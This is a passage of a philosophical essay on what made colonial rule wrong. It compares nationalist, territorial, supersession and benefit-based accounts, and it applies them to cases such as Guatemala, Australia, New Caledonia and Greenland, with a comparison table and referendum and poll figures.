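Nationalists draw a more political conclusion from the importance of culture. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz argued in 1990 that people belong to "encompassing groups", whose culture shapes much of their lives, including their work, food and ceremonies. Members do not earn their place in such a group and cannot easily swap it for another. Their well-being depends partly on whether the group prospers, and their self-respect partly on whether others respect the group. Self-government often helps a group protect its culture and win that respect. On this view, colonial rule was wrong because it withheld political recognition from cultures that needed it.

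Unlike the nonautonomy assumption, this explains why an Algerian doctor whom the French treated as competent in every way could still have felt degraded when they mocked the religion he grew up with.

Stilz objects to nationalism on the ground that a state should not favour one of its citizens' cultures over the others. This objection is especially serious for former colonies, because almost every colony contained several cultures. Independent Algeria made Arabic its official language but did not give Tamazight, the language of its large Berber minority, the same status until 2016, so Berber speakers who had resented French schools still had some reason for resentment after independence.

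A nationalist can reply that a state may recognise several cultures at once, as Belgium does with three official languages. This seems right, and Margalit and Raz did not think that every encompassing group needs its own state. But the reply weakens the case against colonial rule. If several cultures can flourish under one government, a foreign government could presumably let them flourish too. The nationalist would then have to show that it was unlikely to, which is a claim about the results of colonial rule.

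### Contempt without a colony

One people can disrespect another's culture without governing it. In 2017 American films took 88 per cent of the Mexican box office, while foreign-language films took about 1 per cent of the American one. Chan and Patten (2023), in *What's Wrong with Neocolonialism*, argue that such imbalances can be wrong even if free trade is generally good and no culture is dying out. They are concerned with social equality, in which people regard and treat one another as equals. Colonisers used to infer that a people lacked ability from its supposed lack of cultural achievements. An American who never sees a film made by Mexicans has one less chance to discover their abilities.

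Chan and Patten know of no study that directly tests whether trade in films or books changes such attitudes, so they say only that an imbalance in that trade is wrong insofar as it sustains contempt. Mexico imports Hollywood films but is independent, and some Americans may still think Mexicans less capable than themselves. Since such contempt can exist without colonial rule, contempt for a people's culture cannot fully explain why ruling them was wrong.

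Ruling over people does make contempt for them more dangerous. A filmgoer who thinks little of Mexican culture can avoid Mexican films, but a colonial official with a similar opinion of his subjects' culture could remove their language from the schools. His subjects could object both to his contempt and to his power to act on it. Ypi and the republicans already make the second objection.

Chan and Patten also observe that people who sincerely regard one another as equals may still fail to treat one another that way because of the institutions they act through. They call this "practical failure", as opposed to the "recognition failure" of people who do not see others as equals.

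### The respectful governor

A colonial governor might learn the local languages, support local poets and keep the local courts open. He might believe that his subjects could run the country as well as he does, but still rule them because his government wants a naval base in the harbour.

If the fundamental wrong is believing the nonautonomy assumption, this man does not commit it. Agrawal and Buchanan can still condemn him for any economic injustice he commits, and they would also say that depriving his subjects of collective self-determination was a serious wrong. But they could not trace that wrong to the nonautonomy assumption.

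Agrawal and Buchanan might prefer to say that the governor treats his subjects as minors whatever he thinks of them, since he makes decisions for them that competent adults make for themselves. Their wording allows this, because they say that the assumption could also be called the "inferior status assumption", and one can give people an inferior status without believing that they deserve it. The governor who respects his subjects would then be a case of practical failure. This version of the view is more persuasive, because his subjects have reason to care about their position as well as his opinions. But it makes the wrong a matter of who decides for whom, which brings Agrawal and Buchanan much closer to the political accounts they criticise.

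On Valentini's sketch, whether the governor disrespected the people he ruled does not depend on his opinion of them, or on his love of their poetry. He disrespected them if he took over a reasonably just country against the decision of its own institutions, but not if the country was unjust or its people have since accepted his constitution.

Saeed's account is harder to apply. The governor accepts that his subjects have knowledge and takes an interest in it, but he decides which parts of it count. British colonial courts in Africa often enforced customary law except where British officials found it repugnant to "natural justice, equity and good conscience", and the governor's courts operate on similar terms. Saeed also counts denying people an equal claim to decide on political self-rule as part of the epistemic wrong. A ruler who fully honoured that claim would have to let his subjects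 dismiss him. On Saeed's account, the governor therefore still wrongs his subjects, but only because the account includes a demand for self-government.

Nationalists may have the least to say against a colonial ruler who respects and protects his subjects' culture. He may protect it better than an independent government drawn from the largest group would protect the cultures of other groups. Margalit and Raz could object that his successor might care nothing for the languages or the poets, and that a people's culture should not depend on one man's taste. That risk gives his subjects a good reason to want their own government. But if his successors were certain to be as respectful as he is, the remaining nationalist complaint might be that his country took the harbour for its base.

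## The taking of land, and what the accounts imply for existing states

Territorial accounts hold that colonial rule wronged peoples by taking control of places to which they had a claim. A country that takes a harbour for its naval base, for example, takes something from the people who live around it, even if it governs them respectfully. *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs* (Ferguson and Veneziani, 2020) quotes a 1992 speech in which the Australian prime minister Paul Keating put the loss of land first when he described the injustice to Aboriginal people: "We took the traditional lands and smashed the traditional way of life."

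In *Colonialism and the Taking of Territory*, Moore accepts that domination was part of the wrong of colonialism, but argues that in some colonies the taking of land from its original inhabitants was a further part. She treats cases of necessity separately. The Cherokee removal shows why taking land might be a further wrong. Suppose that the United States had marched the Cherokee west in 1838 but then left them wholly independent, on land just as good. They would still have lost the valleys where they had farmed and buried their dead. Ypi could object that one people had made this decision for another. That is true, but it doesn't explain why an equal acreage in Oklahoma would not make up for the loss.

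In Moore's theory of territory, which appeals to people's ties to particular places, individuals have a moral right of residency and groups have a moral right of occupancy. *Moore's Political Theory of Territory* (2016), a review of her book, explains that for Moore a wrongful taking of land can violate either property or occupancy rights, and that the kind of right violated affects what restitution, apology and compensation should involve. Money may be enough for someone who held a field as an investment. But the Sioux have refused the award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1980, because they want the hills back.

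Moore finds this wrong only in settler colonies, so it cannot be what is wrong with every colony. Ferguson and Veneziani make a broader claim because they define territorial rights as a bundle that includes control over land and resources, the right to make and enforce laws, and the right to decide who and what may cross the border. A foreign government that takes over lawmaking therefore violates territorial rights even if nobody loses land. They agree with Valentini that such violations also happen outside colonies, but they think colonial rule necessarily involves them.

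On this definition, Sweden violates the Canadians' territorial rights when it takes over Canada, even though everyone keeps their house. But the Canadians lose the power to govern themselves, as other accounts also say. Ferguson and Veneziani add that political authority over a place begins with a rightful claim to the land. On individualist versions of their theory, people first acquire land and then consent to a state's authority over it. On collectivist versions, a group acquires a territory together, and its members' property rights derive from the group's.

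### Land rights in the hands of colonisers

Ypi thinks it is dangerous to begin with a theory of how people come to own land, because such a theory also implies that some people do not own the land they live on. Defenders of colonialism used this implication. Grotius held that foreigners could take possession of deserted and unproductive soil within another people's territory. Locke held that people acquire land by cultivating it. The eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel called the colonies of North America "extremely lawful". He argued that hunters and herders occupied more land than they needed, so they had no reason to complain if more industrious nations took part of it.

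Some of these writers accepted that indigenous people could own things. Locke wrote that a deer belonged to the Indian who had killed it, and under the constitution he helped draft for Carolina, the Indians' idolatry and ignorance gave settlers no right to expel them. But he thought hunting gave no one a claim to the land itself. He also had some facts wrong, since many American peoples farmed, and the first English colonists at Jamestown and Plymouth survived on corn that Indians brought them. Ypi grants this but thinks the theory would cause trouble even if its users had known the facts, because some peoples did move from place to place.

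Locke also said that anyone who takes land must leave "enough and as good" for others. Ypi interprets this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, as requiring the first inhabitants to give up land, even land they are attached to, when needy newcomers arrive. The philosopher A. John Simmons, whom Ypi quotes, says that on such a view Native Americans who refused to yield would be showing "a kind of nonculpable moral ignorance".

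Claims based on occupancy, such as Moore's, depend less on farming. Ypi objects that living in a place is different from governing it, and that colonisers exploited the difference. Grotius accepted that a river belonged to the people through whose territory it flowed, but his right of free passage still let merchants use it. At first, the trading companies needed only this right, and Ypi writes that the East India Company operated in concert with Indian authorities for over two hundred years.

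This overstates the harmony, because the Company overthrew the ruler of Bengal in 1757, a little over a century and a half after its foundation. The events of 1765 support her point better. The Company had recently helped to defeat the Mughal emperor's army, but it still acknowledged his title when it took his revenue from Bengal, acquiring the right to collect taxes there through a formal grant from him.

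Ypi concludes that we should ask who was entitled to decide whose land it was, rather than whose land it was. Since neither side can fairly judge its own case, she treats all claims to territory as provisional until the two peoples have set up institutions to decide between the claims.

### Staking a claim

Ferguson and Veneziani reply that colonisers' use of a theory discredits it only if they used the best version. They think Locke and Vattel asked too much of the first inhabitants. If people owned only what they continuously used, nobody could own a keepsake in storage, and no country could keep a nature reserve. Simmons, who also defends a theory based on labour, holds that a tribe can acquire land through activities such as hunting, fishing and seasonal migration.

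Ferguson and Veneziani also describe a weaker test, which requires only that a group make it clear to others that it has claimed a particular area. Indigenous peoples passed this test when they fought the settlers, who could hardly have thought afterwards that the land was unclaimed. Most colonisers also did not obtain land by fair exchange. In 1621 Dutch merchants killed or enslaved between 10,000 and 15,000 people on the Banda Islands to get control of nutmeg. Where colonisers did sign treaties, force or fraud often made the other side's consent worthless, as with the Mughal emperor's grant.

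They also reject Ypi's interpretation of the proviso. Suppose Bob, who is well off, leaves home without food, sits on Alice's doorstep and stays until he is hungry. Feeding him might be kind, but Alice does not owe him part of her house. In their view, the proviso protects people who have less than a fair share, not everyone in need. They argue that even if a fair share is an equal one, colonisers collectively controlled more resources at home than the peoples they colonised did, and a poor settler had a better claim against his rich compatriots.

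This argument works well against the Dutch in Banda but less well against the British in Australia. In 1788 perhaps a million people or fewer lived in Australia, which is more than thirty times the size of Great Britain, where about nine million lived. By area, the British had much less than an equal share. Ferguson and Veneziani could answer that much of Australia is desert and that shares should be measured by value. But the value of land depends on what people know how to do with it, and Vattel would have said that this supported his argument.

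So they have a good answer to the charge that their theory gives indigenous peoples no claim to land, but what they say about the size of that claim doesn't answer Ypi's question. Even if the British were entitled to some of Australia, they were not entitled to decide for themselves how much and then take it. A territorial account needs something like Ypi's fair procedure to settle such disputes. Ypi's account may also need some prior claim to land, and Nine argues that it does.

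### What residents owe one another

Ypi treats established uses of land as preferences and compares them with a taste for red clothes. If you like wearing red, I should consider that when I buy you a birthday present, even though red has no special value.

Nine challenges this comparison when she worries that newcomers could reopen Val and Adrien's plan for a cinema. Her concern is residents' existing obligations to one another, not property. Imagine farmers who have long promised to leave enough water in a river for the villages downstream. Settlers arrive, join a common assembly as equals, and help to pass a law that diverts the water. The farmers must now break either their promise or the law, a choice the settlers don't face because they made no promise. As Nine puts it in a passage that Weltman quotes, a resident in this position "may not be able to help doing wrong". An assembly that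 gives everybody one vote can therefore put residents at a disadvantage.

This seems to be a gap in Ypi's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Indigenous critiques of settler colonialism as responses to both domination and the dispossession of land, customs and traditional history. A custom of sharing water is much more like a promise than like a taste for red. Ypi can reply that a fair assembly would listen to the farmers, but the assembly could listen carefully and still outvote them.

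Nine proposes that existing associations have moral weight of their own. If so, it would be wrong for newcomers to override them, even through a fair procedure. This view would protect the farmers, but it would also protect whatever association happened to exist when the newcomers arrived.

### Why not colonise Guatemala?

Weltman asks why it would be wrong for Germany to colonise Guatemala today. On Nine's account, it would be wrong because Guatemalans have a political association that Germans have no right to ignore. But that association exists because Spain colonised the territory in the sixteenth century. If the association now has moral weight, it seems that colonisers can acquire a right against other colonisers by staying long enough.

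Weltman thinks Nine could reply in two ways. She could say that the old injustice has ended, so what began as a colony is now an association worth protecting. But this would condemn every possible new colony only if the same were true of every former colony in the world, which is hard to believe. Or she could say that only *just* associations have moral weight. But then, if Guatemala has not put right the injustice of its origins, its association has none, and Nine has not shown that colonising it would be wrong in itself.

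Weltman's 2024 article is titled *Colonialism Is Per Se Wrong Only if Colonialism Is Not Per Se Wrong*. The following argument for that claim draws on his reply to Nine. Suppose that colonial rule is wrong per se. Then a German takeover of Guatemala would wrong the Guatemalans, which requires that their association have a claim against outsiders. But Spain created that association by colonising, which on the same supposition was wrong. If that wrong continues, the association has no claim, and at least one new colony would not be wrong. If the wrong has ended although nobody undid the conquest, then an association that colonisers imposed can become legitimate, so nothing about such associations makes them wrong in every case. Either way, colonial rule is not wrong per se.

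Both halves of this argument are open to question. If a thief steals a painting and the owner later lets him keep it, the thief now holds it rightfully, but stealing it was still wrong. Similarly, the conquest of Guatemala could have been wrong in itself even if the present state is legitimate. A defender of the per se view only has to say that the *relation* between ruler and ruled must have changed, so that the state no longer exercises colonial rule.

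The other half assumes that if the Guatemalan state has no claim against Germany, nobody does. Ferguson and Veneziani consider a similar case in which group B steals land from group A, and colonising group C then takes it from B. Since B had no right to the land, C does not violate B's rights, but it still violates A's. About two-fifths of Guatemalans are Maya, and a German government would override their claims just as Spain did.

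The other Guatemalans have a complaint too. In 2001 an English court ordered the police to return a stolen car to a man who had known that it was stolen. Neither he nor the police owned the car, and the police had no better right to it than he had. Likewise, a defect in their state's origins would give Germany no right to govern Guatemalans. Ypi would say that the Germans had again imposed an association on people who had no say in it. Weltman's argument is therefore strong against a theory that bases the whole wrong on the value of the existing association, but much weaker against one that bases it on people's claim not to have outsiders decide for them.

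Weltman points out that his own instrumentalism avoids the problem, since he can condemn a new colony in Brazil without first deciding whether Brazil has made up for the old one. This is a practical advantage, but it does not settle what Brazil still owes to the peoples whose land it occupies.

### How an old injustice might end

Philosophers who think that such debts can lapse usually appeal to supersession, the claim that later changes can end a historical injustice without its being reversed. Waldron defended this idea in 1992 with an example. Several groups live on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group greedily forces its way into a neighbour's, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the neighbour's, and the neighbour must now share it with everyone. The intruders still use the same waterhole, but their use of it is no longer unjust.

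Waldron suggests that something similar may have happened in countries such as New Zealand and Australia, where millions of people who took no part in the original theft now have nowhere else to live. Ypi objects that if other people's needs can cancel a people's right to its land, the same needs would show that it never had a right to exclude outsiders, so there would be no injustice to supersede. But Waldron can answer that the right always depended on circumstances. The neighbours could turn others away while water was plentiful, and lost that right when it became scarce. Ypi's objection holds only if the settlers were already in desperate need when they arrived, which was true of some settlers but not of most trading companies.

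A more serious difficulty is that nobody on the plain caused the drought, whereas in Australia the settlers and their governments brought in the people whose needs now count against returning the land. Stilz's example of Hawaii raises the same worry. If supersession covers such cases without any conditions, a government that wants to keep stolen land has reason to fill it with settlers as quickly as possible. Waldron's thesis can still justify letting the settlers' grandchildren stay, because they did not choose where to be born, but it gives much less support to the government that sent their grandparents.

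In an earlier article that Weltman discusses, Nine makes a related distinction, arguing that Waldron confuses a right to live in a territory with a right to govern it. The intruders' right to drink from the waterhole after the drought does not imply a right to run it. She holds that the original people's right to sovereignty does not fade with time, although restoring it need not force anyone else to leave. Since the settlers' descendants now have a political association of their own, she thinks the two groups should share sovereignty if possible.

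Weltman replies that this brings back the conflict Nine wanted to avoid, because indigenous people must again fit their obligations around those of newcomers. This is a fair objection to Nine's use of such conflicts to keep newcomers out, but a weaker one to sharing power with people who have already been there for generations. In 2024 the province of British Columbia recognised the Haida Nation's title to all of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off Canada's Pacific coast, under an agreement that left private homes and farms with their owners. The agreement shows that a government can recognise an old claim to land without evicting anybody, although it falls well short of restoring Haida sovereignty because Canada keeps its authority over the islands.

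Ypi gives a different account of supersession, in which the injustice ends when the laws track the wronged group's will and the effects of the unequal beginning disappear. Returning land is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to end it. She thinks returning land may be a good way to make amends, but only because it gives people what they want, "regardless of why they want it". On this view, the United States could return the Black Hills to the Sioux while denying that it had ever owed the hills to them. The Sioux might accept the hills, but they could reasonably resent being told that the land was never owed to them.

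Ypi's examples of a repaired relation are Guadeloupe and Martinique, two Caribbean islands whose inhabitants are French citizens and elect members of the French parliament. She says that no injustice is currently being committed there, which is doubtful by her own standard. In 2009 a general strike closed much of Guadeloupe for six weeks, and many strikers blamed high prices partly on the economic power of families descended from slave owners. Whether the relation has been repaired also depends on which wrong is meant. French colonists killed or drove out most of the indigenous Kalinago in the seventeenth century, and most islanders today descend from Africans the colonists enslaved. Equal citizenship may repair France's relation with these islanders, but it does nothing for the few surviving Kalinago, most of whom live on other islands.

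### States that remain in the wrong

If neither time nor reform has ended the injustice everywhere, many existing states may still be in the wrong. Valentini objects that Ypi's principle seems to condemn every state. But a state can owe land, money or power to a people within its borders and still be entitled to collect taxes and arrest burglars, just as a company that owes its workers back pay may go on trading.

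The accounts differ on what such a state owes, and to whom. According to Ferguson and Veneziani, past theft undermines the legitimacy of present inequalities, including those between countries, because people who trade fairly with stolen assets still profit from the theft. This could give Bolivia a claim against Spain, as well as the Aymara a claim against Bolivia. Ypi's account also applies well beyond former colonies. If nobody's claim to territory is secure until fair institutions have settled it, Sweden's right to close its borders or keep its iron ore is also open to challenge. Moore thinks peoples can have a right to occupy particular places, which such institutions would also have to respect.

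Whichever account is right, a people that lost its land to settlers usually cannot win much by voting. In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to create the Voice, an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander body that would advise parliament. About 60 per cent voted against it, although polling places in remote, mostly Aboriginal communities generally recorded large majorities in favour. Every adult citizen had an equal vote, but Indigenous people are now about 4 per cent of Australia's population, largely because of what settlers did.

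## Whether real benefits cancel the wrong

Defenders of colonial rule have long pointed to its benefits, including hospitals, railways, courts and the end of local wars. Historians dispute how large these benefits were and who received them. Philosophers disagree about whether the benefits, if they were real and reached the colonised, would cancel the wrong.

### What a benefit can do

Suppose a neighbour enters your house while you are away. If you had asked him to deal with emergencies and he comes in to stop a burst pipe, he does not wrong you. If you had told him never to come in but he hears a child screaming inside, he is right to break down the door, though he owes you a new one and must leave once the child is safe. If he moves in for a month and mends your roof, you benefit, but he still had no right to be there.

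The benefits of colonial rule could mean that the rulers wronged nobody, could outweigh a wrong that remains, or could only reduce the total harm. Rulers who wronged nobody have nothing to apologise for, but those who did wrong for a good enough reason still owe something to the people they wronged, and have to stop once that reason no longer holds.

Instrumentalists think benefits can remove the wrong altogether. For Weltman, no wrong remains if a colony has good effects. Buchanan's 2004 test is narrower. A government passes it only by protecting basic rights through decent means, so a railway that merely made people richer would not help it pass.

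Stilz argues that good government cannot legitimise foreign rule by itself, but can outweigh a people's claim for a time if nothing else protects basic rights. Ypi also accepts that improvements can offset the wrong of imposing an association, and she leaves open whether someone could even be obliged to end the first of her two forced marriages and start the second. But she adds that the relation would be "no less wrong". Renzo says a benign colonial power would be less bad than the actual ones but still wrong, so in his account benefits only reduce harm.

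Altman and Wellman argue that outsiders may not weigh the benefits at all if a people can govern itself adequately, just as Jane and Jack's neighbours may not weigh the better school. Among republicans, Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal that institutions should promote, so he could in principle accept a takeover that left people less dominated overall, while Gädeke rejects such a trade-off. If Agrawal and Buchanan are right, some benefits also demean the people they help, as when an official builds a clinic because he thinks the villagers could never run one.

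A benefit can outweigh a wrong only if people could not have had it without the wrong. Siam, now Thailand, was not under European rule in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when its government abolished slavery and built railways with the help of foreign engineers. A defender of French rule in neighbouring Indochina would therefore have to show that people there could not have had railways on similar terms. Benefits could also justify foreign rule only for a limited time. An emergency might justify some months of it, but Britain governed India directly for almost ninety years.

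### Verdicts on the five cases

The table below applies the accounts to five cases. In the benign colony, subjects are governed well but have no vote. In the enfranchised annexation, a dictatorship's people receive equal votes in a larger state. In the justice-neutral takeover, Sweden absorbs Canada. In the welcomed takeover, outsiders replace tyrants, and most subjects are glad. In the contented colony, subjects endorse foreign rule that they cannot change or end.

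"Wrong" means that the takeover or the rule itself wrongs people, even if other reasons outweigh that wrong. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from an account's conditions but that its author has not stated for that case or for cases of its kind. The table assumes that the people concerned could govern themselves adequately and, except in the last two cases, would rather do so.

| Account | Benign colony | Enfranchised annexation | Justice-neutral takeover | Welcomed takeover | Contented colony | Condition that matters most |
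|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan's 2004 test | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Depends* | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Whether taking over a legitimate state without asking is itself a serious injustice |
| Weltman | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Not wrong | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Good effects |
| Democratic view | Wrong | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Depends* | Wrong* | Whether the subjects have an equal vote |
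| Valentini, equal status | Wrong* | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong* | Equal standing for individuals |
| Valentini, disrespect | Depends* | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong* | Whether the rulers broke the accepted rules of a reasonably just community |
| Ypi | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong* | Wrong* | An equal part in making the association and in running it |
| Stilz | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong* | Depends* | Depends* | Whether people freely value the cooperation itself |
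| Altman and Wellman | Wrong | Wrong* | Wrong | Depends* | Depends* | Whether the people are willing to run their own state |
| Renzo | Wrong | Wrong, as annexation | Wrong, as annexation | Wrong* | Wrong* | Whether people are still committed to deciding things together |
| Pettit | Wrong* | Wrong at the taking* | Wrong at the taking* | Depends* | Wrong* | Whether the subjects share control of the government |
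| Agrawal and Buchanan's fundamental wrong | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* | Whether the rulers treat people as unfit to manage their own affairs |
| Saeed | Wrong* | Wrong* | Wrong* | Wrong* | Wrong* | Whether people's claim to decide on self-rule counts |
| Margalit and Raz | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* | Whether the group's culture prospers and has others' respect |
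| Ferguson and Veneziani | Wrong | Wrong* | Wrong* | Depends* | Depends* | Whether people's approval amounts to consent |
| Moore's second wrong, taking land | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Not wrong* | Nobody loses land in these cases |

Some accounts are less lenient than they appear in the table. Moore also condemns domination, and Agrawal and Buchanan count the loss of collective self-determination as a serious wrong, though not the fundamental one.

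### Equal votes in somebody else's state

If France annexed Libya and gave Libyans the vote, they would gain a share of power, which a railway would not give them. If people's only political claim is to equal standing as individuals, the vote fully satisfies that claim and leaves no wrong to outweigh. Democrats and Valentini can therefore accept the annexation while condemning the benign colony. Stilz objects that even Libyans with the vote may prefer to keep their own political community.

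Greenland shows what this preference can mean in practice. Denmark ended Greenland's colonial status in 1953 by making it part of the Danish state, with two seats in the Danish parliament. Greenland's provincial council agreed, but the islanders did not vote on it. In 1972 about seven in ten Greenlandic voters opposed joining the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, but Greenland had to join because Denmark as a whole voted in favour. Greenland gained home rule in 1979, held its own referendum in 1982 and left the Community in 1985. Christiansen (2026), in *Folkeafstemninger flyttede Grønland*, reports new research that treats the 1972 vote as the start of Greenland's gradual path to greater self-determination, but also examines how far formal powers have brought real political influence.

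A democrat can reply that Greenlanders simply lost a vote in 1972, as Copenhagen's opponents of membership did. That is correct if the Danish realm was the right group to decide. But if Greenlanders were entitled to decide separately, voting in the larger count did not give them what they were owed. Equal votes therefore cancel the wrong only for someone who already thinks the annexed people had no right to decide separately.

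### Subjects who are glad

Valentini finds nothing wrong in itself with a takeover that the people taken over welcome, while it is wrong on Ypi's account. They disagree about whether it is enough for people to get what they want or whether they must also make the decision themselves.

Stilz gives an example that supports the second answer, although her own account seems to support the first. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she prefers to decide with them. If the dean overruled them, she would consider it disrespectful even if he imposed her favourite candidate. Similarly, a tyrant's subjects might like their new government and still resent that a foreign general chose it. On her account, their gladness is also not yet affirmation. If they welcome an invader because they expect to live better, they are judging him by what he provides and have not begun to sustain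 institutions with him.

Renzo's comparison of a tyrant and a coloniser to two successive hypnotists supports the same conclusion, but the hypnotised woman did not want the second hypnotist to come. In the welcomed takeover, most of the tyrant's subjects want the invaders and would have voted to ask for them if they had been free to vote.

We can judge the overthrow of tyrants separately from what comes next. In December 1971 the Indian army defeated the Pakistani forces in East Pakistan, which had killed hundreds of thousands of Bengalis. Crowds welcomed the Indian troops, who left the new state of Bangladesh within about three months. In January 1979 Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and many survivors were relieved, but Vietnamese troops stayed for ten years to protect a government that Vietnam had installed. Ypi's complaint has little force against the Indian intervention,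 since Bengalis had already elected leaders who could take over. It grew stronger against Vietnam's intervention the longer the troops stayed. The danger from the surviving Khmer Rouge forces may have outweighed the complaint, but the Cambodians' relief in 1979 did not mean they had chosen the government they had in 1985.

### Subjects who cannot change their minds

People in a contented colony affirm a government that still dominates them. Under the conditions in Stilz's 2015 article, the colony's rulers might do no wrong. She later added the condition that people must be able to withdraw a government's authority, and under that condition the rulers do wrong. Pettit and Ypi condemn the colony without needing this extra condition.

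The later condition is an improvement. But suppose the contented subjects changed their minds. If they could make their rulers leave, they were never living in a colony, because they could end the arrangement. If they could not, their support was never what kept the rulers in power. Contentment may still be valuable, because people who endorse their institutions escape the alienation that the Irish felt under British rule. But it does not answer the complaint that the subjects have no power to remove their rulers.

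On Renzo's account, the contented colony is also wrong, but with an awkward exception. The account applies only to people who are committed to deciding things together, so it leaves out subjects so comfortable that they no longer care to. A coloniser could then escape the charge by governing well until people lost interest in politics. Renzo's objection to colonisers who force their values on people would not apply to these rulers, because they have forced nothing on anyone. He could answer that children born in the colony might still want a say when they grow up.

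### Do people accept competent foreign rule?

The sociologist Michael Hechter argued in *Alien Rule* (2013) that people come to accept foreign rulers who govern effectively and fairly. He considers rulers effective if they provide access to a growing economy and ample public goods that suit the local culture, and fair if they follow just procedures. His examples include medieval Genoa, China in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, modern Iraq and two Japanese colonies. He also extends the argument to company mergers and stepfamilies.

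The most relevant comparison is between Taiwan, which Japan took from China in 1895, and Korea, which it annexed in 1910. Koreans resisted much more. In the spring of 1919, huge crowds demonstrated for independence, and Japanese forces killed at least hundreds of them. Hechter found that resistance in the two colonies was greatest in the early years of occupation, and weaker where local elites had more opportunities and the government was fairer. Elites who lost their traditional authority and had little to gain from collaborating were more likely to join a nationalist movement.

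This is good evidence against the claim that people always reject foreign rulers. It is weaker evidence that fair government produced the difference, because Korea had been a single kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan was a frontier province with a more divided population. Some people also don't resist a government they don't affirm, because they are afraid or because it has given their leaders good jobs. Japan kept order in Taiwan partly by making groups of households answer for one another's conduct, which falls well short of the free conditions that Stilz requires. Taiwanese activists who did not take up arms still wanted a share of power. Between 1921 and 1934 they petitioned the Japanese parliament fifteen times, without success, for an elected assembly of their own.

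From the 1190s, Genoa's feuding clans brought in a *podestà*, an outsider who governed the city for a year at a time and whose conduct they could examine when he left. His neutrality made him useful. But the Genoese hired him on their own terms and could decline to renew the arrangement, so he was more like a friend asked to keep the key to the alcohol cabinet than a colonial governor. Neither Ypi nor Pettit has reason to object to him. His success shows that people may reasonably want a foreigner to govern them, but not that they would accept one they could not dismiss.

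### Votes in Bermuda, Tokelau and New Caledonia

A free vote is better evidence of what people want than the absence of a rebellion. Several dependencies have voted on whether to leave or loosen their ties with the state that governs them, and none of the votes below has led a dependency to leave.

| Vote | Proposal | Needed to pass | Turnout | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, August 1995 | Independence from Britain | A majority of votes, and 40% of registered voters | 59% | 26% |
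| Tokelau, February 2006 | Self-government in free association with New Zealand | Two-thirds of valid votes | 95% | 60% |
| Tokelau, October 2007 | The same | Two-thirds of valid votes | 88% | 64% |
| New Caledonia, November 2018 | Full sovereignty and independence from France | A majority of votes | 81% | 43% |
| New Caledonia, October 2020 | The same | A majority of votes | 86% | 47% |
| New Caledonia, December 2021 | The same | A majority of votes | 44% | 3.5% |

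Bermudians rejected independence by almost three to one. But the main opposition party, which favoured independence, wanted a general election to settle the matter and urged its supporters to stay at home. As a result, the votes against came from well under half of the registered electorate. The vote shows that few people wanted independence enough to ignore the boycott, but not that most Bermudians valued their tie to Britain. Some of those who voted no were probably thinking of the island's financial industry. Stilz recommends well-supervised plebiscites to find out what people want. But a plebiscite does not record voters' motives, which matter on her account because she thinks there is less reason to respect institutions that people sustain only out of self-interest.

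In Tokelau, three atolls with about 1,500 people, a majority twice voted to change their relation with New Zealand, but both proposals fell short of the required two-thirds, the second by 16 votes. Tokelau's own assembly had chosen that threshold, so New Zealand did not impose the result, but these votes are not evidence that people preferred to remain a dependency.

New Caledonia comes closest to the repeated votes with high turnout that Stilz wants. Under an agreement of 1998, France let the territory vote up to three times and excluded most recent arrivals from the roll. This partly addresses the worry that a coloniser can win any referendum by sending settlers. The indigenous Kanak people make up about two-fifths of the population. In 2018 the two mostly Kanak provinces voted heavily for independence, while the richer and more populous south voted heavily against it. A majority overall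 voted to remain French, but most Kanaks evidently did not affirm French rule.

The third vote is almost useless as evidence of opinion. After a wave of Covid deaths, Kanak leaders asked France to postpone it so that families could mourn according to custom. France refused, the independence parties boycotted the vote, and 96.5 per cent of those who took part voted to stay. For Ypi, the dispute over the date matters as much as the result, because one party to the relationship, France, decided alone when the other would vote.

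In May 2024 French legislators approved a constitutional change that would have let more recent arrivals vote in New Caledonia's provincial elections. The territory had two of the 577 deputies in the National Assembly. More than a dozen people died in the riots that followed, and France suspended the change. In July 2025 negotiators at Bougival, near Paris, agreed on a "State of New Caledonia" that would remain part of France. The main independence coalition rejected the agreement the following month.

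We can't tell from any of these votes whether the governing state dominates the territory. After the 1995 referendum, Britain still appointed Bermuda's governor and kept its legal power to change the island's constitution, as it did in the Turks and Caicos Islands. Voters don't gain final authority by choosing to leave it with another state. A republican should care less about how Bermudians voted than about whether they could have left by voting the other way, and whether they can call another vote. A standing right to leave would give them some control over British power even if they never used it.

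### Greenland and the United States

Greenlanders have recently had to consider exchanging one foreign ruler for another. Shortly after Donald Trump renewed his proposal to acquire the island, Verian's *Opinion poll in Greenland, January 2025* (2025) asked 497 adults, "Do you want Greenland to leave Denmark and become part of the United States?" Of these, 85 per cent said no, 6 per cent said yes, and 9 per cent were undecided.

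A poll by the American firm Patriot Polling earlier that month had found 57.3 per cent of 416 residents in favour of joining the United States. EBU Spotlight's *Opinion poll finds majority of Greenlanders support joining the U.S* questions the firm's reliability because of its ranking, which is based on its earlier polls. Opinion can hardly have moved by fifty points in a fortnight, and later polling is consistent with Verian's. Reyner's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 610 adults between 18 and 28 January 2026 in which 76 per cent rejected joining and 16 per cent did not know. *Το 76% των Γροιλανδών δεν θέλουν τις ΗΠΑ λόγω του συστήματος υγείας* (2026), in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, reports that the other 8 per cent thought joining would be beneficial. If the pollster asked whether joining would be beneficial, the question differed from Verian's, so the fall from 85 to 76 per cent need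 not mean that opposition had softened.

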